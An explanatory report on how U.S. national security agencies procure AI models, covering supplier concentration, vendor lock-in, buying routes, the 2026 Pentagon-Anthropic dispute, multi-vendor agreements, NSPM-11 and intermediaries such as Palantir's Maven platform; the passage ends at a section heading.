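# Supplier Diversity and Dependence in Government Procurement of AI Models

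## How national security agencies obtain AI models

National security agencies, meaning a country's armed forces and intelligence services, get most of their advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies because private companies build most of it. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the U.S. Congress's Government Accountability Office, cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. A small group of developers trains the general-purpose systems that can write, summarize, program and analyze. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, Anthropic makes Claude, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. Frontier models are the most capable of these systems at any given time.

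An agency can buy a model in several ways, some of which require no contract with the developer. The question of which companies the U.S. military should depend on became a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) broke with Anthropic while Claude was running on its classified networks.

In January 2026, an analyst on a classified network, a government network that holds secret information and runs only approved software, might ask a chatbot to summarize thirty field reports. The chatbot is part of a platform from Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir's software collects the reports and sends them with the question to the AI model Claude, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The AWS servers use specialized chips designed by either Nvidia or Amazon. The summary then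 appears on the analyst's screen.

The Pentagon gets Anthropic's model through a contract with Palantir. Amazon hosts the service as a partner of both firms, and Nvidia is a fourth supplier if the service runs on chips Amazon bought from it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's only role in such deployments is to provide the model to the department or to a main contractor. Anthropic cannot read analysts' questions, change the model or shut it off. The Pentagon also had its own agreement with Anthropic at the time, worth up to $200 million, but that paid for prototype work. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) treats it as separate from the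 deployment through Palantir.

### Layers of supply, concentration and lock-in

AI is supplied in four layers: chips, cloud, models and platforms. Each layer has its own market and its own small set of sellers. Supplier concentration is the degree to which purchases or essential functions depend on a few suppliers. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. If the analyst's platform offered three developers' models in equal use, the model layer would score about 3,333, but the platform layer would score 10,000 because everything would still run through Palantir.

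*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, on how users of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military intelligence and targeting platform, compared ChatGPT with Grok. The platform had gained a choice of models, but users still reached all of them through Palantir.

Measured concentration also depends on what one counts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four developers agreements with the same maximum value, which by that measure is a concentration score of 2,500. Its classified networks appear to have been much more concentrated. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, and Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely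 reliant on one model." Each had a motive to say so, Anthropic to show its worth and Michael to justify bringing in competitors. But the claim seems fairly reliable because they agreed on it despite being opponents in court.

Counting company names can also mislead. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements for its classified networks with eight firms, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) listed as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are mainly cloud companies, though some of these firms also publish their own models. OpenAI and the startup Reflection train models, SpaceX is included through xAI, and Google makes chips, sells cloud services and trains models. The eight are therefore not all interchangeable for a task such as writing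 a summary.

Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that the buyer stays even when a better or cheaper one exists. It differs from concentration because an agency with four suppliers can be locked in to all of them, while an agency with only one is not locked in if it can leave at little cost.

Contract terms are one of several things that make it hard for an agency to leave a supplier. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they could not share the outputs of a damage-assessment model with state partners because they had not obtained the necessary data rights when they awarded the contract. Staff of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven program, which analyzes satellite imagery, had trouble working out which rights they needed to allow competition later. After a two-day meeting on the question with lawyers and contracting officers,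 they still wanted more training.

Most of the contracts GAO examined were for AI as a service, where the vendor supplies outputs continuously, so the agency keeps little when the contract ends. Officials in charge of some of the more sophisticated systems said that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the model. If they are right, much of the lock-in comes from relying on whoever runs the platform and knows the agency's data, and it would remain if the agency switched models. GAO looked at 13 acquisitions, only four of them at the Pentagon, and does not present them as representative.

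Another source of dependence is accreditation, the security approval a product needs before it may run on a government network. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A competitor without such a clearance starts well behind, at least when the government isn't rushing to approve it.

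The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, told them in April 2025 to write terms on vendor lock-in into their AI contracts and to encourage bidders to offer data and models that a customer can move elsewhere. A senior official at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, explained the reason to GAO's auditors, saying that agencies should avoid committing themselves to the AI equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, two search engines of the early 2000s.

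### The buying routes

National security agencies obtain AI models through five routes. For each route, the table lists the agency's contract partner and the source of the rules on use.

| Route | The agency's contract is with | Rules on use come from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agreement | The model developer | Whatever the two sides negotiate |
| Cloud catalog | The cloud provider | The provider's terms and the developer's license |
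| Intermediary's platform | The intermediary | The agency's contract, and the policy the intermediary accepted from the developer |
| GenAI.mil | Each supplier, through the Pentagon centrally | The Pentagon's agreements, for which it demands an "any lawful use" clause |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Nobody, or a contractor that installs it | The license published with the model |

An agency can obtain AI models through several routes at once. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that, in November 2026, was building tools for military units on GenAI.mil, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform.

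### Direct agreements, and the law behind them

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, so the four companies together could receive up to $800 million. The office did not say how much it had obligated, meaning actually committed. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a series of steps. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support.

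GAO described these agreements as other transaction agreements (OTAs), and Anthropic's as a two-year prototype agreement, although the office and much of the press called them contract awards. The distinction determines what each side can do in a dispute.

An ordinary federal contract comes under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchases, which supplies standard clauses, a framework for intellectual property, and a procedure for disputes. The government may order changes or end the contract whenever that suits it, which lawyers call termination for convenience. In return the contractor has protections, above all under the Contract Disputes Act. During a dispute, the contractor usually has to keep working and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. Instead of writing a new contract, an agency can also order from GSA's schedules, which are catalogs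 of approved vendors with prices already negotiated by GSA. In August 2025 GSA reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for use across the government, under a program called OneGov, so developers had direct deals outside the Pentagon as well.

Other transaction agreements (OTAs) sit mostly outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Congress lets the Pentagon use them for research, prototypes and, under some conditions, follow-on production. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to OTAs, so the parties may copy its procedures into their agreement, write their own, or include none. Tillipman concludes that the parties have rights to terminate, complain and receive compensation only to the extent that the agreement provides them, so the choice of legal form "becomes decisive once the relationship turns adversarial."

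There are decent reasons to use OTAs anyway. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a FAR contract can take two years to award, and that by then the agency is no longer buying innovation. OTAs also spare companies new to government work some burdens, such as the special accounting systems that federal contracts can require. GAO's auditors see weaker accountability and transparency as a drawback. Tillipman's account seems to imply a further drawback for a buyer worried about dependence, because a negotiator who forgets to ask for a right under an OTA has no default rule to fall back on.

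The largest direct deal since then is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced on 27 February 2026, within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI did not say whether it was an OTA, a FAR contract or something else. The published parts allow any lawful use and tie sensitive cases, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, to existing laws and policies, which the government interprets. OpenAI says that the model runs only in the cloud, and that the company controls access and operates its own safety filters. In its own deployments, Anthropic had a written limit but no technical means of enforcing it. Because some of the OpenAI agreement's wording is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which provision prevails if OpenAI's filter blocks a request that the lawful-use clause would permit.

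### Cloud catalogs and intermediary platforms

Cloud companies rent out models as well as computers. Amazon's catalog, Bedrock, offers models from several developers, and a customer with an Amazon account can start using one without buying anything from its developer. The agency pays Amazon and accepts both Amazon's terms and the developer's license for the model. It can switch to another model in the catalog without changing its cloud contract, so buying this way may well make it less dependent on any one developer but more dependent on Amazon.

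The catalog must be available on a network that the agency may use. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data up to "secret," one step below top secret, as *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains. Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. By then it had been used on secret data for some months through a different route.

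Anthropic reached its first classified customers through Palantir, an intermediary or integrator, meaning a firm that builds other companies' models into software it sells to agencies. On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that they would offer Claude to U.S. intelligence and defense agencies, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reported that the model was available inside Palantir's AI platform. Palantir already had an accredited Level 6 environment, and AWS supplied the secure hosting, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*. Anthropic therefore did not have to build and certify its own secret network before its first classified customer could use the model. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner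 platforms. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier developer that officials could use on classified networks.

CDAO said in July 2025 that staff could also use recent models through Ask Sage, which powers an Army workspace for language models, or use those built into the department's data platforms, including Maven.

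When an agency obtains a model through an intermediary, it has a contract with the intermediary, which has a separate commercial agreement with the developer. The two agreements have different terms and remedies. Anthropic limited the Pentagon's use of Claude through this kind of arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department's platform partners had agreed to a usage policy looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026, that policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Michael knew of the arrangement, and his memorandum justifying Anthropic's exclusion referred to the "Terms of Service of their existing contract with our Prime contractor."

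How much power this gives a developer is debatable. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes several ways a supplier can shape a military customer's choices without formal authority. It can write restrictions into its terms or the model's behavior, change the model in an update, or threaten to withdraw. The paper's argument is conceptual and includes no experiments. The court's findings confirm that the restrictions were real but undercut the point about updates, because the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems was static and Anthropic could not alter it from outside. A newer version arrives only as a complete replacement, after the cloud provider and the department have tested it. Anthropic could still withhold the next model and its cooperation.

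An intermediary can also bring in a model that the agency did not ask for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer support chatbot that GSA had not required. GAO auditors warn that agencies that acquire AI this way may have no contract terms covering it, and so may face unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time.

### GenAI.mil and models run in-house

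In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a shared portal to commercial models for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials had announced that it would offer models from several developers, but for almost nine months it offered only Google's Gemini. By July 2026 the portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok became available on 31 August 2026.

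Units that use GenAI.mil sign no agreements themselves because the department deals with the suppliers centrally. When it discussed adding Claude in fall 2025, it told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses." Claude was never added to the portal. An unnamed official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the department was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock." Having three developers on the portal does make the supply of models less concentrated. But all three models are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers unclassified work, so an analyst could not use them there on secret reports. Another official complained to Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API through which an agency's own software could call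 the models.

The remaining route is to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has released. The agency can run the model on its own computers without a standing relationship with the developer. The developer cannot monitor the work or withdraw the copy, and its only control is through the license, which may restrict certain uses. However, the agency needs its own chips and people who can install, test and maintain the model, so it replaces dependence on a model developer with dependence on chip suppliers and its own staff.

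In practice, contractors often adapt and run models for agencies. Meta made its Llama models available to U.S. defense agencies in late 2024 through partners including Palantir, Amazon, Lockheed Martin and Scale AI. Scale AI adapted Llama 3 into a version called Defense Llama, for tasks such as planning operations and analyzing an adversary's weaknesses, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. An agency that gets a model this way still depends on an intermediary, although it could in principle hire another firm to run the same model. The Air Force went partway toward having its own service by working with the nonprofit Wright Brothers Institute on a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. They worked under a partnership intermediary agreement, which, like an OTA, falls outside the FAR.

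### The dispute with Anthropic in outline

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

- **9 January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into all AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept.
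- **27 February:** After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months for a phase-out. Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier.
- **Early March:** Hegseth made the designation formal, under two separate laws. Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington.
- **1 May:** The Pentagon announced replacement agreements for its classified networks, without Anthropic, as Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported.
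- **27 August:** The California court struck down one designation.
- **25 September:** The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then the Pentagon had moved most classified work to other models.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November.

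## The case for contracts with several model developers

The Pentagon responded to its break with Anthropic by signing up more suppliers. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, has explained the policy several times since. His main reason is that the lead in AI changes hands every month and maybe every week. In September 2026, Vincent reported, he said that depending on one model was therefore a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic." He asked reporters to imagine that the only model had been Gemini, or some other model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier." A customer with only one supplier can be left with an outdated model even if that supplier cooperates fully.

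Michael also said on CNBC on 1 May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that this partner had not wanted to work with the department in the way the department wanted, according to Breaking Defense. Having several suppliers helps when one falls behind and another has a better model, but it protects the Pentagon against such a refusal only if other suppliers accept its terms.

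### What an extra model is worth

Suppose five developers are equally likely to have the best model in any given month. On average, an agency with access to one developer's models has the best model a fifth of the time, and an agency with access to three developers' models has it three fifths of the time. But the second agency benefits from its extra contracts only if it can start using each new best model before another overtakes it.

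Switching models is hard on classified networks. Michael told a conference that he could not simply turn on other models when the dispute began, because these systems "take a lot of work to integrate on," according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. Even on the unclassified GenAI.mil, ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months after officials had said they would come soon. If the lead changes monthly, an agency that starts the approval process when a new leader appears will always be late. Michael's argument therefore supports keeping several models approved and running at once, which takes more work than signing several contracts.

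Rand Waldron, a vice president in Oracle's cloud business, gave the federal technology news site Nextgov/FCW a version of the argument that depends less on speed, Defense One reported. He expects different models to suit different jobs at the same time, such as writing code, managing supply chains or targeting. Michael's account of the Maven platform fits this. He said users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude but found Grok much faster than either. Neither man is neutral, since Oracle sells the cloud services on which several models would run and Michael was defending a decision he had already made. The Pentagon hasn't published a test that compares the models on its own work.

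Michael's reasoning also counts against shutting out Anthropic. If nobody can predict who will lead next month, excluding one of the likely leaders risks losing access to the best model. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that many people across the federal government thought Anthropic's tools better than its competitors', and that military users had been slow to give them up. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, despite the ban. The Pentagon could answer that even a very good model is not fully available if its developer forbids some uses.

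### Price, bargaining power and terms

Price competition is the textbook reason to have several suppliers. If two models can do the same job, an agency can compare their prices and move work to the cheaper one. Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has saved money this way. All four July 2025 agreements had the same spending ceiling, and the Pentagon did not announce what, if anything, it would pay under the May 2026 agreements.

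There is more evidence on bargaining power, which depends largely on what a buyer can do if talks fail. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms when, by both sides' account, the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified systems. The Pentagon then needed months to phase Claude out. Roslyn Layton, a technology-policy researcher, argued in a commentary for Federal News Network that being able to swap vendors and benchmark their performance gives the Pentagon negotiating power it has not consistently had in decades.

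Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, objects to how the department has used that power. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about "any lawful use," and wrote that the department appeared to be using other suppliers to press the company into removing its limits. Anthropic kept its limits, and a spokesperson eventually confirmed that the department had stopped using its products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. So far, the alternatives have helped the Pentagon stop using a supplier but have not changed that supplier's position.

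A direct contract also lets the department negotiate the rules on use itself. When the department used Claude through Palantir, those rules came from a policy that its platform partners had accepted. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins 2026) cites Michael's conclusion that the U.S. military cannot leave its rules and policies in the hands of one private company. This is a reason to deal with developers directly, even if the Pentagon had only one. Several direct agreements would also let the department leave a developer that insists on unwelcome terms.

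### The agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon announced seven of its eight AI agreements for classified networks on the morning of 1 May 2026 and added the eighth, with Oracle, a few hours later. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the eight companies will deploy their products on Impact Level 6 networks and on Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing details. The Pentagon gave no date for when the models would run.

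Michael sorted the companies into open-source developers, proprietary model developers and infrastructure companies. Layton's commentary sorts them more finely, by what the Pentagon expects from each. It lists SpaceX only as a source of connectivity, although SpaceX also supplies Grok.

| Company | Main contribution | Own frontier model that could replace Claude |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models | ChatGPT |
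| Google | Models, cloud, chips | Gemini |
| SpaceX | Satellite communications, models | Grok |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | None released publicly as of July 2026 |
| Nvidia | Chips | None in general use as a substitute |
| Microsoft | Cloud and software | None in general use as a substitute |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud | None in general use as a substitute |
| Oracle | Cloud | None |

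By this count, three of the eight train frontier models that could replace one another for general work such as summarizing reports. Reflection might become a fourth, although Warren asked Hegseth why the department had chosen a company that had yet to release a model publicly. A more generous count would include Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which also publish models, but Michael put Microsoft and Amazon under infrastructure. Eight equal suppliers would score 1,250 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, while three equal developers would score 3,333.

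In July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four frontier developers. By May 2026 its list of suppliers had doubled but included only three of those four. On the classified networks, however, the number of frontier models will rise from one to three once all of them are running. Much of that increase was agreed before May, since Warren's letter refers to terms that xAI and OpenAI accepted in February. The May announcement added Google to the classified suppliers, along with a good deal of infrastructure.

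Some of these companies also supply several layers. Using Grok makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one model but more dependent on SpaceX, which it also relies on for communications.

### The range of models on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's most widely used source of AI models, is on its unclassified network. The May press release reported that more than 1.3 million people had used it in five months, with tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reported more than 1.7 million users by 31 August. Both user counts include people who tried the portal only once. The May figures imply roughly 15 to 75 prompts per person over the five months, so the average user was not yet relying on it heavily.

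Nor do the figures show demand for a choice of models, since Gemini was the only one available until the end of August. Users can now choose among three:

- Gemini for Government, from Google, which has been there since the portal opened.
- ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, which offers chat, file handling, shared projects and custom assistants. The Pentagon intends it for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.
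- Grok for Government, from SpaceX's Starshield AI brand, which has fast and slower "expert" modes and reusable "playbooks." The Pentagon's examples of its use include market research by purchasing staff and supply-chain management.

In May, Andrew Mapes, then acting deputy head of the department's AI office, told Federal News Network that the Pentagon wanted to add models to GenAI.mil at Impact Levels 6 and 7 as well, and expected more to become available within a few months. The August additions were cleared for Level 5.

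More models may not fix what holds users back. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a personal subscription, produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal, saying users could not build agents there or connect a model to an email inbox. The complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of thousands of agents reported in the press release, unless the word is being used in two different senses.

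### What NSPM-11 orders

On 5 June 2026 President Trump instructed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems to prefer having several AI suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update their procurement processes so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors." The stated aim is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff.

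The memorandum also directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source technology from "diverse suppliers across the private sector, large and small." Agencies may customize technology or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. But the memorandum sets no minimum number of vendors and no limit on any vendor's share. An agency could give nearly all its work to one developer, keep a second on a small contract, and still claim to comply.

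Another provision requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which service members depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Taken literally, this may affect OpenAI more than Anthropic. The California court found that Anthropic could neither change nor shut off the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, whereas OpenAI says that it controls access to its model and runs its own safety filters, which prevent a use whenever they block a request. The summary in the White House's *Fact Sheet* is less strict, because it also allows a company to disable or degrade a system with prior approval. On that reading, the Pentagon could approve OpenAI's filters.

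The memorandum requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies, unless the agency head grants a temporary waiver. The requirement covers subcontractors, so it can apply to a developer whose model is supplied as part of Palantir's software. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text does not mention usage limits, but this interpretation is plausible given the dispute under way at the time.

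Trump blamed earlier administrations for the "dangerous dependencies on single vendors." That is partly right, since Anthropic's partnership with Palantir began in November 2024. But the Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025, under Trump, and still had no alternative on its classified networks almost a year later.

### The October deadline and Congress

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish the results of their reviews, and there is little public evidence of what they changed. The visible progress was in the choice of models. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil about five weeks before the deadline, and Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. Neither shows that a new developer can now get onto a classified network faster, which was the purpose of the review.

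On 20 October the Pentagon's contracting policy office did issue standard contract terms for buying language models. The terms implement a different order, Trump's 2025 directive that the government's models be truthful and ideologically neutral, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which relied on DefenseScoop's reporting.

Congress could write a preference for several suppliers into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, but the fiscal 2027 act is unfinished. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate's had cleared committee. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*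 (Legal 500, 2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take over both chambers and the parties divided over total spending and Iran.

The House and Senate versions of the FY2027 NDAA both make "government purpose rights" the default, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). These rights could make it easier to leave a supplier, because they let the government use a contractor's technical data for its own purposes and share it with other companies that work for it, including a replacement contractor. The Senate's version is narrower and does not say how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. Field discusses the measure together with the bills' "right to repair" provisions, and the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major reforms of that kind would survive, according to Defense Daily's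 *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Even if the measure passes, it would probably help more with the interfaces and documentation around a model than with the model itself, which developers license on their own terms.

The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act already calls for model contract terms on data rights that minimize dependence on proprietary information, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. These terms help only if negotiators insist on them. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* raised that doubt about optional terms in a defense policy bill, but welcomed them as a hedge against excessive dependence on technology companies.

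A more direct proposal is the Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act, a House bill from 2025. According to Congress Docket's *To provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*, the bill would have the Pentagon promote competition when it buys cloud services and general-purpose models, give priority to systems that work together, and penalize vendors that misuse government data, for example by training commercial products on it.

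### Several suppliers on the same terms

All eight companies in the May announcement accepted "lawful operational use," and suppliers have since come under more pressure to accept such terms. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations against Anthropic. It held that a supplier's attempt to restrict the use of its model can count as a supply chain risk even without hostile intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A developer that wants limits on use now risks exclusion under that ruling as well as termination under NSPM-11. The Pentagon may therefore end up with several suppliers that all have the same policy on use.

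Identical terms do little harm to Michael's main purpose. If the Pentagon wants protection against a model that falls behind, they are even an advantage, because it can move work from one developer to another without renegotiating what the work may be. The models still differ in speed and quality. But a range of suppliers can't act as a check on the military, with at least one company objecting to a dangerous use, when all three developers have given up the right to object.

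It is also unclear how uniform the terms are. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had agreed to identical contract language, and whether any had received terms that the department had refused Anthropic. At the time, the department had disclosed little about the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use.

Strict terms might also reduce the number of suppliers. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that the measures against Anthropic have made contractors more cautious and raised concerns about a chilling effect on American AI. The May list is somewhat reassuring, because eight companies signed up after seeing what happened to Anthropic. But only three of them have frontier models, so losing one in a similar dispute would leave the Pentagon with two.

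### Integration work and the option to compete again

Each added supplier also means more work. Suppose an agency has 20 applications that use AI. With one model it has 20 combinations to test, and with three it has 60. If each developer releases four versions a year, the agency goes from 80 rounds of testing a year to 240. A common interface saves much of the programming, because each application and each model needs only one connection to it. The agency still has to test each combination, since a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

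Pentagon officials seem aware of this. Waldron told Nextgov/FCW that they are asking cloud companies to prioritize connecting their systems with one another. Layton, who favors using several vendors, concedes that this makes integration harder and coordination more complex, but thinks a closed system controlled by one company is a worse risk and much harder to undo.

The best reply to both objections is that the Pentagon can hold a new competition for any part of a mixed system. Waldron cites the precedent of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, under which the Pentagon has standing agreements with four cloud companies and can choose among them for each order. If it bought models this way, it could have OpenAI write its intelligence summaries one year and Google the next without accrediting a new supplier. Even if the developers all accepted the same rules on use, they would still have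 to compete on quality and price.

Contracts with several developers work only if the agency keeps its own data, prompts and tests in a portable form and actually holds competitions. The law on other transaction agreements lets the Pentagon move from a prototype to production with the same company, without a new competition, if it chose that company competitively. Busy officials will often find that easier than holding another competition. Toh and Mullins point to reports that the military is relying more broadly on OpenAI, so the Pentagon may be acquiring a new main supplier. It should be able to leave OpenAI more easily than it left Anthropic, but only if Gemini and Grok are by then doing enough work on the classified networks to take over.

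## The case for buying through intermediary software firms

Every model the Pentagon buys has to work with the department's data, on its networks and inside the software its staff already use. Intermediaries sell the work of making it fit. The best argument for buying through them starts from the fact that the lead in AI keeps changing hands, which is also the starting point of Emil Michael's argument for having several developers. An agency should therefore treat the model as a replaceable part and choose its long-term supplier for the work it will need whichever model it uses: joining data from many sources, enforcing access rights, keeping audit records, gaining accreditation and fitting the software to the mission.

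Gathering data is a larger job than it looks. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's AI program Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. The remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, which also quotes an assessment of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using the Maven Smart System, about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Claude reached classified networks only in November 2024, so a frontier language model probably had little to do with that result. Most of the gain must have come from joined-up data and computer vision (software that labels objects in images).

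Language models seem to speed up military targeting. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an unnamed intelligence official credits them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Nobody has published how the official arrived at those numbers. Even if they are right, a very important model can still be replaceable if several good ones exist.

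Secrecy makes the surrounding work harder. Anyone who uses a language model on confidential data has to avoid exposing information to the wrong people (Fortune, 2026). Security approval is also burdensome enough that some firms specialize in helping others get it. One of them, Second Front, helps technology firms meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks, and its chief executive told Military Times that demand had risen massively since the break with Anthropic.

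### One request, step by step

When the analyst asks for a summary of thirty field reports, Palantir's platform handles the request roughly as follows, judging by the company's public documentation and CSIS's account of Maven. Palantir wrote the documentation for its commercial customers, so the classified version of the platform may differ in detail.

1. The platform checks what the analyst may do. Palantir's *Enable AIP features* describes two levels of permission for using its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), the layer through which Maven calls language models. An agency can presumably let people read reports without letting them put those reports through a model.
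2. It collects the reports, leaving out any that the analyst has no right to see. In 2024 the Maven system at U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
3. It selects a model. Palantir lists models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and each customer's administrators decide which families to switch on. Commercial users can then pick from a catalog. On classified networks the choice was far narrower, and until 2026 Claude powered Maven's language features.
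4. It sends the reports and the question to the model, which writes the summary. According to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, the outside companies that host models keep none of this text, do not train on it and give their staff no access to it.
5. It records the exchange, so that an auditor can later trace who asked and which data went in.
6. It puts the result where the user needs it. In Maven that is often a shared map, on which a user can select a target, compare nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

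Only the fourth step needs a language model, so in principle the agency can move from Claude to ChatGPT without changing the other steps.

Under this arrangement, the intermediary also knows far more than the developer about how the military uses a model. According to Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, Michael has alleged that Palantir told the Pentagon that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its models in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denies having discussed specific operations with Palantir outside routine technical matters. Whichever account is right, Anthropic could not have checked for itself whether its models were used.

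### Project Maven

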